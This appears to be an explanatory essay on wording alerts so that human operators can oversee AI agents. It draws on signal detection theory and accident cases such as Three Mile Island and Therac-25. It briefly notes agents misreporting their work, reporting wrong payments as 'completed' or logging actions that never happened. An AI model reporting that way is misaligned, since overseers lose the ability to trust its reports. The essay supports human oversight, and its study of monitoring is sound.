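# Designing alert wording for human operators who oversee AI agents

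## What an alert must tell the person overseeing an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, email or a command line. The operator is the person who oversees one or more agents and can stop them, correct them or approve their next actions. Few operators can follow every step, so they learn most of what they know about their agents from alerts, which are short messages about what an agent is doing, how likely its output is to be right, and when a person must step in. If an alert is badly worded, operators may ignore it or over-read it, taking it to mean more than it does.

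Ordinary software needs less supervision than an AI agent because its designers fix its behaviour in advance. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." An agent decides what to do while it runs, and some of its actions spend money or have irreversible effects. Foster argues that oversight then becomes less about giving commands than about allocating scarce attention.

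Suppose one operator at an online shop watches twenty agents that process customer refunds. Each agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order, works out whether the shop owes money and sends the payment. Three messages appear on the operator's screen: "Refunds completed", "92% confident" and "Action required: review".

"Refunds completed" is a status message, which describes the state of an agent or its task. All twenty agents show it many times a day, nearly always when nothing is wrong, and the operator soon stops reading it. An operator who does read it may think "completed" means "checked and correct". But the software may post the message as soon as the agent has sent its last payment request, before the bank has accepted anything and without comparing the refunds with the orders.

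A confidence statement, such as "92% confident", expresses in words or numbers how likely an AI system's output is to be right. If the figure is about 90% for every refund, it doesn't help the operator choose which cases to open. The operator could also take it to mean a 92% chance that the shop owed the money, when it may cover only the classification of the email as a refund request. Even if it did mean that the shop owed the money, eight refunds in a hundred would be wrong, which few shops would accept.

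"Action required: review" is an escalation because the agent is handing a decision to a person. The wording doesn't make clear whether it is an approval request, in which the operator must allow or deny one action before that action runs. A busy operator can easily put the message off because it includes no customer, amount or deadline. The operator may also read too much into "review" and assume that the agent has stopped and is waiting. If the agent has carried on, money leaves the account while the message sits in the queue. The operator may also conclude that someone has checked the nineteen agents that show no such message and found them in order.

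### Monitoring and intervening

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of such oversight based on two activities, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continually checking a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Intervention means responding to a risk that monitoring reveals by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision or having the system retrained. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to take it.

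The refund messages fall short of this definition. "Refunds completed" supports only monitoring, and it gives the operator no benchmark for checking whether the completed refunds match the orders. "Action required: review" calls for intervention without giving the operator the understanding needed to intervene. If the payment has already gone out, the operator also lacks control. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can produce an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

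Gaube and colleagues also distinguish increasingly demanding forms of oversight, which need different alerts. In a handover, a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. An agent that cannot find an order can trigger this alert itself, and the message has to describe the situation well enough for a newcomer to continue. Error detection is harder. For example, an agent may pay the wrong customer and still report the payment as "completed", with nothing in its own record marking it as wrong. The agent's self-report cannot serve as the alert in such a case, so the shop needs an independent monitor that compares payments with orders and records the observed state. At the most demanding level, which they call synergy, the person steps in on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, and the person and the agent together do better than either would separately.

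### The stages between a message and an action

Research on product labels and workplace signs offers a model of how a warning can change someone's behaviour. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes this communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who processes it in stages. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) gives their order: attention switches to the warning and stays there, then come comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and possibly behaviour. Processing can stop at any stage, according to *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001).

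The operator in the refund shop can fail at each of these points. The operator may miss "Action required: review" because it appears in the same grey type as forty status lines, or may see it but not know what to review. Another operator may understand the message but disbelieve it because the last thirty reviews turned up nothing. Even an operator who believes it may not act if opening the case takes three minutes and a colleague is waiting for an answer. A bigger font fixes only the first of these failures, and more urgent wording does little for the rest.

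Wogalter and colleagues list four components of a warning's text: a signal word that attracts attention and shows the level of hazard, a description of the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. They want each to be explicit, so "Severe lung injury can result" is better than "You could be injured", and an instruction should name the protective equipment to wear. They also want brevity, and allow the writer to drop any component that the others make obvious. By that standard the shop could replace "Action required: review" with "Check now: agent 7 will refund $480 on a $48 order at 15:00 unless you stop it." The alert can leave out that the shop might lose $432, since the two sums make that plain, but it has to say that the payment will go ahead by default, because no operator could guess that.

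*Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) describes how operators handle alarms in industrial control rooms, where an alarm is an alert that requires a timely response. Operators observe the alarm, accept it (usually by pressing a button that silences it), analyse it, investigate if they must, correct the fault and monitor the result. In one example, an alarm reports an overheated pump but doesn't indicate the cause, which may be a faulty pump, an empty storage vessel, a blocked pipe or a closed valve. Control engineers told Stanton that even when an alarm seems to need investigation, they may first try to correct and cancel it, just to see what happens. An operator who clicks "retry" on a stuck refund is doing much the same, with the added risk of paying the refund twice.

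Stanton also notes that an alarm that attracts the operator's attention necessarily distracts them from other work. Stanton cites experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people dealing with one fault would not act on another. When an operator oversees twenty agents, each alert therefore takes their attention from whatever they were doing when it arrived.

### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

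Across hundreds of messages, the question becomes statistical, and signal detection theory supplies the terms. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the theory for any task that requires telling two kinds of case apart. Suppose the shop's monitor gives every refund a score for how odd it looks. Harmful refunds score higher on average than legitimate ones, but the scores overlap because a large legitimate refund can look odd and a small theft can look ordinary. The monitor raises an alert whenever the score exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

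The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Moving the criterion down raises both, and moving it up lowers both. The only way to raise the hit rate while cutting the false-alarm rate is to reduce the overlap between the groups. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the averages of the two groups lie, in standard deviations:

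d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.282. A d′ of 0 means that the monitor cannot tell harmful from harmless at all. The measure c locates the criterion relative to the neutral point between the groups:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The value of c is negative if a monitor is biased towards flagging and positive if it is biased against it. For a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, z(H) is 1.282 and z(F) is −1.645, which gives a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. This monitor is sensitive, with a slight bias against flagging.

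The formulas assume that the scores in both groups follow normal curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. If the spreads differ, d′ changes even when only the criterion has moved. With AI agents, the groups may also change, for instance after a model update or once fraudsters learn which emails get through.

Operators also sort cases into those that need action and those that do not, so they have their own sensitivity and criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov report research on juries in which the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. An urgent word in an alert may well have a similar effect, making operators readier to step in everywhere without helping them tell which cases need it.

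In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) also separated two kinds of operator response to a monitor: compliance, which is acting when an alert appears, and reliance, which is trusting that all is well when none does. Both terms describe observable behaviour, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses, and imply nothing about how the operator feels about the system. The distinction is easy to forget because reliance leaves no trace on the screen. For example, an operator who opens refunds only when an alert appears is relying on the monitor the rest of the time.

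### Nine true alerts in five hundred

Let the twenty agents carry out 10,000 actions in a day, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, meaning how often the dangerous event occurs among everything under watch, is one in a thousand. A monitor with a 90% hit rate flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions. With a 5% false-alarm rate it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The operator receives about 509 alerts, more than one a minute over an eight-hour shift, and 9 of them are true. The share of alerts that are true is the positive predictive value, here 1.8%. With b for the base rate, the general formula is:

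positive predictive value = H × b / [H × b + F × (1 − b)]

The result surprises people partly because "a 5% false-alarm rate" sounds as if 5% of the alerts were false, when in this case 98% are. The monitor is still useful, because a flagged action has a 1.8% chance of being harmful, almost eighteen times the 0.1% chance for a random action. Of the roughly 9,490 actions without an alert, only one is harmful. Relying on the absence of an alert is therefore almost always right, but it still lets through a tenth of the harmful actions.

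Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% reduces false alerts to about 50 and raises the positive predictive value to about 15%. But if the shop only raises the threshold on the same monitor, d′ stays at 2.93 and the hit rate falls to about 64% by the formulas, so three or four harmful refunds a day go unflagged instead of one. To keep the 90% hit rate, the shop needs a monitor with a d′ of about 3.86.

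| Monitor | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alerts that are true | Checking time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% hits, 5% false alarms | 9 of 10 | about 500 | 1.8% | 25 hours |
| Same monitor, stricter threshold | about 6 of 10 | about 50 | 11% | 2.8 hours |
| Better monitor, 90% hits, 0.5% false alarms | 9 of 10 | about 50 | 15% | 2.9 hours |

The same arithmetic applies in other fields. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that even very sensitive detectors at very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true). Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found that this holds for collision warnings in cars, because collisions are rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*,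 considered a small computer network with a million log records and two break-in attempts a day, each attempt affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every attempt would need a false-alarm rate of around one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, and Axelsson judged that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. That judgement drew on research in power stations and other plants, because Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security.

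If all 509 refund alerts include the word "dangerous", the word will be wrong 500 times a day. An operator who takes the alerts in random order has about a two-in-five chance of seeing no true ones in the first fifty. By then the operator will have learned to discount the word, even in later alerts that deserve it. A shop can avoid this by describing what the monitor detected without judging it. "Refund is ten times the order total" remains true even when the refund is legitimate. The shop can then reserve "dangerous" for the few kinds of alert that have mostly proved right.

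Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them needless. It usually results from a deliberate choice to set alert thresholds very low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers in safety-related workplaces do this because their priority is to avoid missing a critical event. Operators who keep getting false alarms then respond more slowly and less often. An alert can also be accurate but needless. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) distinguishes false alarms, which signal a crisis that has not occurred, from nuisance alarms, which annoy operators because they don't account for context. For example, forty alerts about "unusual refund volume" on the day of a product recall would be accurate but still a nuisance. The decline in response is not uniform, however,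 as some driving-simulator studies cited in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) found similar compliance despite different false-alarm rates.

### When reading an alert pays

An operator who skips alerts may be careless, or may have worked out, roughly and without writing it down, that they are not worth the time. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, treat the response to an alarm as a decision under uncertainty. The operator can act on it at once, ignore it, or cross-check it against other information, and cross-checking takes time away from other tasks. If p is the probability that the alert is true, L the loss that a check would prevent and C the cost of the check, then checking pays when:

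p × L > C

When p is 1.8% and each check takes three minutes, checking is worthwhile only if L exceeds about 170 minutes of the operator's work. At $30 an hour, that is about $85, so a wrong refund of $40 is too small to justify the check. With the better monitor, p is 15% and the break-even loss falls to about 20 minutes, or $10.

If all 509 alerts look alike, the rule gives the same answer for each, so a strictly rational operator would check them all or none. Checking them all would take 25 hours a day, and checking none would make the monitor pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in computer security. Manzey and colleagues note that many people in laboratory experiments do neither, and instead respond to about the share of alarms that they believe to be true. An operator at the refund shop who did this would open 9 of the 509 alerts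 more or less at random, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of finding a true one.

The rule leaves a good deal out. It assumes that a check finds the error. If checks catch only half of the wrong refunds, the break-even loss doubles to about 340 minutes, and if the payment has already left and the bank cannot recall it, a check may save nothing. Checks can also do harm when an operator blocks money that a customer is owed. Operators do not know p, and with so few true alerts they will need a long time to learn it from experience. Some losses also cannot be converted into minutes. A shop can price a wrong refund, but the oversight that Gaube and colleagues have in mind also protects health and fundamental rights.

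The rule understates the value of checking because it counts only the loss in the case at hand, and one wrong refund may expose a fault that all twenty agents share. Gaube and colleagues assign such findings to a separate layer of systemic oversight, in which developers look at behaviour in aggregate and repair the system. If the operator who finds the error has no way to report it to the developers, the check prevents the loss in that one case but doesn't help them fix the shared fault.

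### What wording can change

Wording affects the rule mainly by changing C, the time it takes to check an alert. The alert that shows the $480 refund beside the $48 order contains most of what the operator would otherwise have to look up. If it shortens a check from three minutes to twenty seconds, the break-even loss at 1.8% falls from about 170 minutes to about 19, roughly the same reduction as a tenfold cut in false alarms. Checking the whole day's alerts then takes under three hours. These figures are optimistic, since the operator is still interrupted 509 times and may miss more in a twenty-second check, but they show how much faster checks could help.

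Specific wording lets the operator treat alerts differently instead of acting on all or none of them. A sum, a deadline and a reason help the operator judge the possible loss in each case and, to some extent, the probability that the problem is real. In signal detection terms, evidence in the message can raise the operator's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell real problems from false alarms. A stronger signal word on every message can only shift the criterion, which is how much evidence the operator needs before acting. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists once examined all images with a liberal criterion and then re-examined the positive ones with a conservative criterion. A monitor and an operator can divide these two steps between them, provided the alert gives the operator something to re-examine. Specific wording can also prevent much over-reading. "Payment requests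 sent, not compared with orders" is longer than "Refunds completed" but harder to mistake for confirmation that the refunds were correct.

Alert wording can't help the operator catch the tenth harmful refund, because the monitor raised no alert for it. Wording also can't change the share of alerts that are true, which is 1.8%. Only a better monitor, or a change in what it watches, can raise that share. Suppose that 8 of the 10 harmful refunds are among the 1,000 largest. If the original monitor watched only those 1,000, it would raise about 57 alerts a day, and one in eight would be true. However, it would miss the two harmful refunds among the smaller ones.

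## Accident investigations: alerts that misled trained operators

The refund shop is invented, but investigators have found that messages with the same faults contributed to real accidents. The operators in these cases worked in control rooms, a cancer clinic and a missile-warning centre. None oversaw an AI agent, so the cases apply only where an agent's message could have the same fault.

### Three Mile Island: a command that looked like a result

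At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped supplying water to the steam generators. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, a relief valve opened to let off the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. Up to this point the plant had worked as designed. The valve should have closed again thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping through it.

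Operators at Three Mile Island took an indicator light on the control panel to mean that a valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and through a drain line that the operators were using to remove what they thought was excess water.

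The operators at Three Mile Island thought the reactor's cooling system had too much water because of an instrument that measured the level in a tank connected to it. Steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into this tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill up completely, so when emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that full flow would have prevented damage to the core even with a valve stuck open.

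Several other readings contradicted the light:

| When | Reading | How the operators took it |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F. One written procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. | Leftover heat, in a pipe that often ran near 200°F because of a small leak |
| First minutes | Pressure fell while the water level in the tank rose. | Too much water in the system |
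| 4:11 a.m. | An alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building. | Water of unknown origin |
| 4:20 a.m. | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core. | They did not recognise it as a sign of steam. |
| After 5 a.m. | The main coolant pumps shook severely. | A threat to the pumps, which they switched off |

Once the operators believed that the valve had closed, they could explain most of these readings in some other way. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later told the Commission that the alarm panel "wasn't giving us any useful information."

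The operators also missed two lights that correctly showed that valves on the emergency water lines were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They took eight minutes to find the closed valves, though the delay did not significantly affect the outcome. In the C-HIP model, these two lights failed at the attention stage, while the relief-valve light got the operators' attention but failed at the comprehension stage.

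The valve's indicator light at Three Mile Island showed a command as if it were a result. The system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the valve did not move and the leak continued. A designer needs circuit state to confirm the signal, a position sensor to confirm that the valve moved, and a flow or temperature reading to confirm that the leak stopped. With the wiring the plant already had, "Close signal sent, position not measured" would have been an accurate label. It would also have given the operators a reason to look again at the hot drain pipe.

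The "Refunds completed" message in the refund shop had the same fault. The light always depended on the same circuit, but an agent that writes its own status text may use "sent" for a command in one message and for a confirmed delivery in the next. That makes its messages harder to interpret than the light. Agent logs have even included actions that never happened.

### Therac-25: a code without a meaning

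The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government regulators' files.

Some of the machine's error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which identified an electronic channel. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. After a fault the software classed as serious, the machine went into "treatment suspend" and needed a complete reset. After a lesser fault, it went into "treatment pause", and the operator could resume up to five times, each time by pressing a single key, P.

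On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The screen showed the settings as "verified" and the beam as ready. But the software had a bug that appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly, and the machine fired a far stronger beam than the doctor had prescribed. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly a hundred times the intended 180, delivered in less than a second.

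The machine then shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". A sheet on its side defined code 54 as a "dose input 2" error, which a technician from the manufacturer later testified meant a dose either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested, so the patient appeared to have received almost nothing. The operator pressed P, as usual after a pause, and the beam struck the patient again. The patient had started to get up to find help, but the operator could not see or hear into the shielded room because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after this accident, the same operator saw the same code while treating another patient, who also died.

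The message "Malfunction 54" did not state the danger or how to respond. It lacked three of the four parts of a warning listed by Wogalter and colleagues, and its only signal word was "malfunction", which staff saw all the time. The Tyler operator testified to having become insensitive to such messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

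A clearer message might have read "Dose unknown and possibly far too high. Do not resume. Go to the patient." It could not have prevented the first overdose at Tyler, because the beam had fired before any message appeared. At best, it would have stopped the operator from pressing P. It might also have led the clinic to take the machine out of use at once. Instead, staff who did not know what the code meant treated other patients with the machine for the rest of the day.

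The dose display was a separate problem because its reading was false. In an earlier accident at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped with an "H-tilt" error and the display read "no dose". The operator resumed treatment four times, and the display read "no dose" each time. A technician from the manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. Explaining "H-tilt" in plain words would have helped little while the display falsely showed that the patient had received no dose.

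Canadian regulators asked the manufacturer to make dose-rate faults suspend the treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P. According to Leveson and Turner, the manufacturer only reduced the permitted retries from five to three. The tools that AI agents use also return bare codes, such as "exit code 1". If an alert shows that code beside a "retry" button, the operator is in much the same position as the one at Tyler.

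### Milford Haven and Longford: too many alarms and no order of priority

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a summary by the Belgian government's Direction risques chimiques, reports that a thunderstorm had disturbed the whole refinery and that by late morning staff had shut down every unit but one. In that unit a low-level alarm led several valves to close. One of them failed to reopen when the level recovered, although the control room received a signal that it had reopened, and several columns and tanks overfilled.

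Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated the accident. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the false valve indication among the causes, along with poorly maintained instruments, control-panel graphics that gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms. HSE also notes that staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion.

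The false valve indication and the flood of alarms are different faults. The indication would have misled an operator even if no alarms had sounded. It may have come from a display that showed the command sent to the valve, as at Three Mile Island, or from a badly maintained sensor, in which case rewording the display would not have helped. The flood would have hidden even accurate, well-written alarms. The lack of an overview made both faults worse, since an operator who could see more liquid entering a vessel than leaving it would have had a reason to doubt the valve indication.

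The best-known alarm counts come from Longford, Australia, where explosions at a gas plant on 25 September 1998 killed two people and injured eight. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), which draws on Andrew Hopkins's book about the accident, reports 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident. It adds that the operators routinely ignored alarms and had little choice.

That explanation fits the incident better than an ordinary day. During the incident, alarms arrived at 12 a minute, a rate that would take almost twelve hours to produce 8,500. Operators had five seconds for each, barely enough to read it and too little to investigate it. On an ordinary day they received about one every four minutes. That was two to three times the 144 a day that a British industry guide recommends, but well below the 1,200 a day that the Energy Institute gives as the average for oil and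 gas plants. An operator can read an alarm every four minutes, so if the Longford operators ignored theirs on normal days, the likelier reason is that too few alarms called for action.

Including a priority in the text of each alarm can help operators during an alarm flood. According to the Energy Institute, plants typically class 35% of their alarms as high priority, while the industry guide recommends 5%. At 12 alarms a minute, following the guide would reduce high-priority alarms from about four a minute to one every 100 seconds, which a person might be able to handle. But a priority label works only if engineers have decided in advance which alarms matter most and what the operator should do about each. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) drew a similar lesson from Milford Haven, concluding that plants should document the response to every alarm and have no more alarms than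 an operator can monitor. Engineering bodies have since written rules for alarm text as well.

### Hawaii: an exercise that was "not a drill"

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The state's emergency management agency had been running an exercise, and took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same alert systems. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated, and its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* blames human error and inadequate safeguards.

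The exercise began when a supervisor phoned, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. Wiley (2018) told the FCC in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* that the recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, it departed from the agency's script and used the text of a real missile alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill". Three warning officers heard it over a speakerphone. Two understood it was an exercise. The third, sitting at the terminal that sends alerts, later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the attack was real.

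The recording's phrases contradicted each other, so its meaning depended on which part a listener caught. Repeating "exercise" three times at each end did not fix this, because a person under stress may well act on the most alarming sentence. AP's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* reported that the FCC, in its final report, advised government workers to avoid "this is not a drill" in exercises.

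The software's wording was also faulty. The state's investigation report, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), describes a drop-down menu that listed "Test missile alert" and "Missile alert" together. After either choice, according to Wiley, the same prompt asked whether the user was sure about sending "this alert". The prompt did not distinguish a test from a real warning or show the text about to go out. Oliveira recommended that the prompt name the action, for instance by asking whether the user wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert".

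Whether that prompt would have prevented the false alert depends on what the officer believed. The words "Real World" might have stopped an officer who knew it was an exercise and had picked the wrong menu item, but they would have made an officer who thought a missile was coming click "yes" with more conviction. The officer refused to speak to the FCC's staff, and Wiley said the staff could not fully judge the officer's claim. Wiley also noted that the officer had correctly remembered the sentence from the recording.

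A rule requiring a second officer to approve the alert would have worked in either case. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate hearing that such a rule would have prevented the false alert because nobody else on duty believed the attack was real. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards* that the agency had no such rule.

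Staff used a "cancel" function five minutes after the alert went out. This stopped the systems from repeating the message, but did not remove it from phones that had already received it or tell anyone that it was a false alarm. Pressing "cancel" on an AI agent's task is ambiguous in the same way, since it may stop further steps without undoing completed ones. A problem similar to the confirmation prompt's can also arise when an agent works on a test copy of a database in the morning and on the live one in the afternoon. If the prompt asks "Run this command?" in both cases, the operator can't tell from it which database the command will affect.

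### Hindsight and rival causes

Accident reports can show that a fault in a message misled people in real conditions. At Three Mile Island, the Commission could compare the wiring of the indicator light with the operators' testimony and a minute-by-minute record of what they did under pressure that no laboratory could ethically create. But its investigators knew from the start that the valve had been open, which made them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was before it happened. A drain pipe at 285°F looks like conclusive evidence to anyone who knows how the accident ended, but it was less striking to a shift supervisor who had often seen that pipe near 200°F and expected it to cool slowly.

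Someone who spent nine months piecing together the events at Longford recalled in an IChemE magazine twenty years later being "struck by the everyday nature of each event". Leveson and Turner warn that they may have unintentionally filtered their account of the Therac-25, and that they lacked detailed information about how the manufacturer developed its software.

The reports also give causes that have little to do with wording. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called the operators' training greatly deficient and their procedures confusing. Thirteen months before the accident, after a similar incident at another plant, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators needed clear instructions to leave the emergency pumps on, but no such instructions reached Three Mile Island. At Longford, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's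 *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, a Royal Commission found that the ultimate cause was the company's failure to give employees the knowledge they needed. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) lists poor alarm management there as one of several organisational failings, along with weak supervision and incomplete investigation of earlier incidents.

In an investigation of the Hawaii alert ordered by the agency's own director, Oliveira pointed to the officer who sent it. The officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and colleagues had been concerned about the officer for over ten years. Oliveira also criticised the agency's management and the design of the software.

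Poor wording can contribute to an accident even when the operators were also poorly trained. Operators who don't understand the plant well have to depend on an indicator light, because they are less likely to notice that it disagrees with a pipe temperature. Operators of AI agents may depend on alerts in the same way, since they may know little about the code or accounts that an agent is changing. But when training and wording were both poor, an accident report can't show how much each contributed.

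These reports also can't establish how often a message misleads people, because investigators arrive only after something has gone wrong. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first accident there, and Hawaii's warning staff had completed 26 missile drills. Nobody recorded how often operators in those years misread a message without causing harm. In September 1977, the same type of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and no serious harm followed. But the plant was running at only 9% power, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the control panel.

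The evidence about the light is strongest for Three Mile Island, but even there the Commission was confident only that more cooling water would have saved the core. To find out whether a light labeled "Close signal sent" would have led the operators to shut the backup valve sooner, researchers would have to give comparable crews the same simulated leak and vary only the label.

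## Guidelines and specifications for alarm text and agent status

Regulators and engineers wrote their rules for alarm text without such an experiment to guide them. The most detailed rules are in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), which reached its third revision in 2020. The commission's staff use its criteria to judge control rooms, but a criterion "is not a requirement", and staff may accept a design that departs from one.

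The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), also known as YA-711, lists 43 numbered requirements for offshore oil and gas. Many of them cite EEMUA 191, the British industry guide that is the source of the limit of 144 alarms a day. The American standard ISA-18.2 covers process plants in general and deals more with managing alarms over a plant's life than with phrasing them.

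### An alarm has to call for a response

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate states the basic rule most plainly: "Every alarm shall require an operator response." ISA-18.2 includes the need for a timely response in its definition of an alarm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants alarms only for conditions outside the normal and expected range that "require operator attention or action", so that the alarm panel stays dark while the plant runs normally at full power. Messages that only describe equipment status generally belong on another display, because in an alarm list they give operators more to read and evaluate.

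The rule is loose, because a purely mental response is enough under the Norwegian document and "attention" is enough under the American one. Even "Refunds completed" could qualify, since an operator can think about it. A stricter test is to write down what the operator should do about each alert, and to turn the alert into a status message if the answer is "nothing". ISA-18.2 includes a similar step called rationalization, in which a team reviews every proposed alarm and documents the reasons for it.

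Some problems need a response from someone other than the operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would send the details of an instrument fault to maintenance staff and tell operators only what the fault means for the plant and how to respond. If an agent's bank login expires, an engineer needs the error code, while the operator needs a message like "Agent 7 cannot issue refunds until IT renews its bank login. Send urgent refunds by hand."

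Operators also have to agree on what accepting an alarm means. In the two practices the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate describes, operators accept an alarm either once they have read it or only after they have dealt with it. Either practice can work if everyone follows the same one. If an agent dashboard shows an alarm as "acknowledged", a second operator could easily assume that a colleague has solved the problem when the colleague has only read the alarm.

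### Naming the equipment and the condition

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, alarm titles should "use standard terminology, and address conditions specifically". "HIGH PRESSURE" meets this criterion, but "TEMPERATURE–PRESSURE" does not, because the operator can't tell which of the two is abnormal. A message on a screen should also give its source, its priority, the abnormal value, and the times the condition began and ended. The operator should be able to find the alarm limit, the immediate actions and the response procedure quickly, though not necessarily in the message itself.

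The Norwegian list is shorter. It includes the priority, severity, an identifier, a descriptive text, and whether the alarm is new, accepted or cleared. The measured value, limit and time are optional, and the message should contain nothing unnecessary. The American position on time seems safer for AI agents. An agent may have taken several more steps since it raised an alert, so an operator who doesn't know the alert's age can't tell whether there is still anything to stop.

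The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wants few shared alarms, such as "Pump Trouble", which any of several faults can trigger. Plants may combine alarms that call for the same corrective action, but should not combine those that call for different actions unless the operator can readily find out which fault has occurred. "Agent needs attention" has the same weakness as "Pump Trouble" if it can mean a missing order, a refused payment or an expired login. But if all twenty agents lose the same bank connection, one alert that lists them is better than twenty alerts. If another fault joins a combined alarm that the operator has already acknowledged, the alarm should flash again.

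Both documents allow abbreviations that operators understand. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate wants each site to keep a dictionary of the terms and abbreviations its operators use. It also warns against relying on equipment codes, since nobody can be expected to recognise 5,000 of them.

Alarm wording is easier to keep consistent in a plant, where engineers write each text in advance, than with an AI agent that writes its own messages. The refund shop could instead have ordinary software fill in fixed templates from the payment system's records. Templates can't describe a problem that nobody foresaw, so the agent might still add an explanation in its own words, labeled as the agent's.

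### Priorities and alarm rates

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate bases alarm priority on the severity of the consequences the operator can still prevent and the time left to prevent them. Damage that can no longer be prevented therefore doesn't justify a high priority. In the refund shop, a $200 payment that will leave in ten minutes should rank above a $480 payment that the bank can't recall, so an alert system shouldn't rank refunds by size alone.

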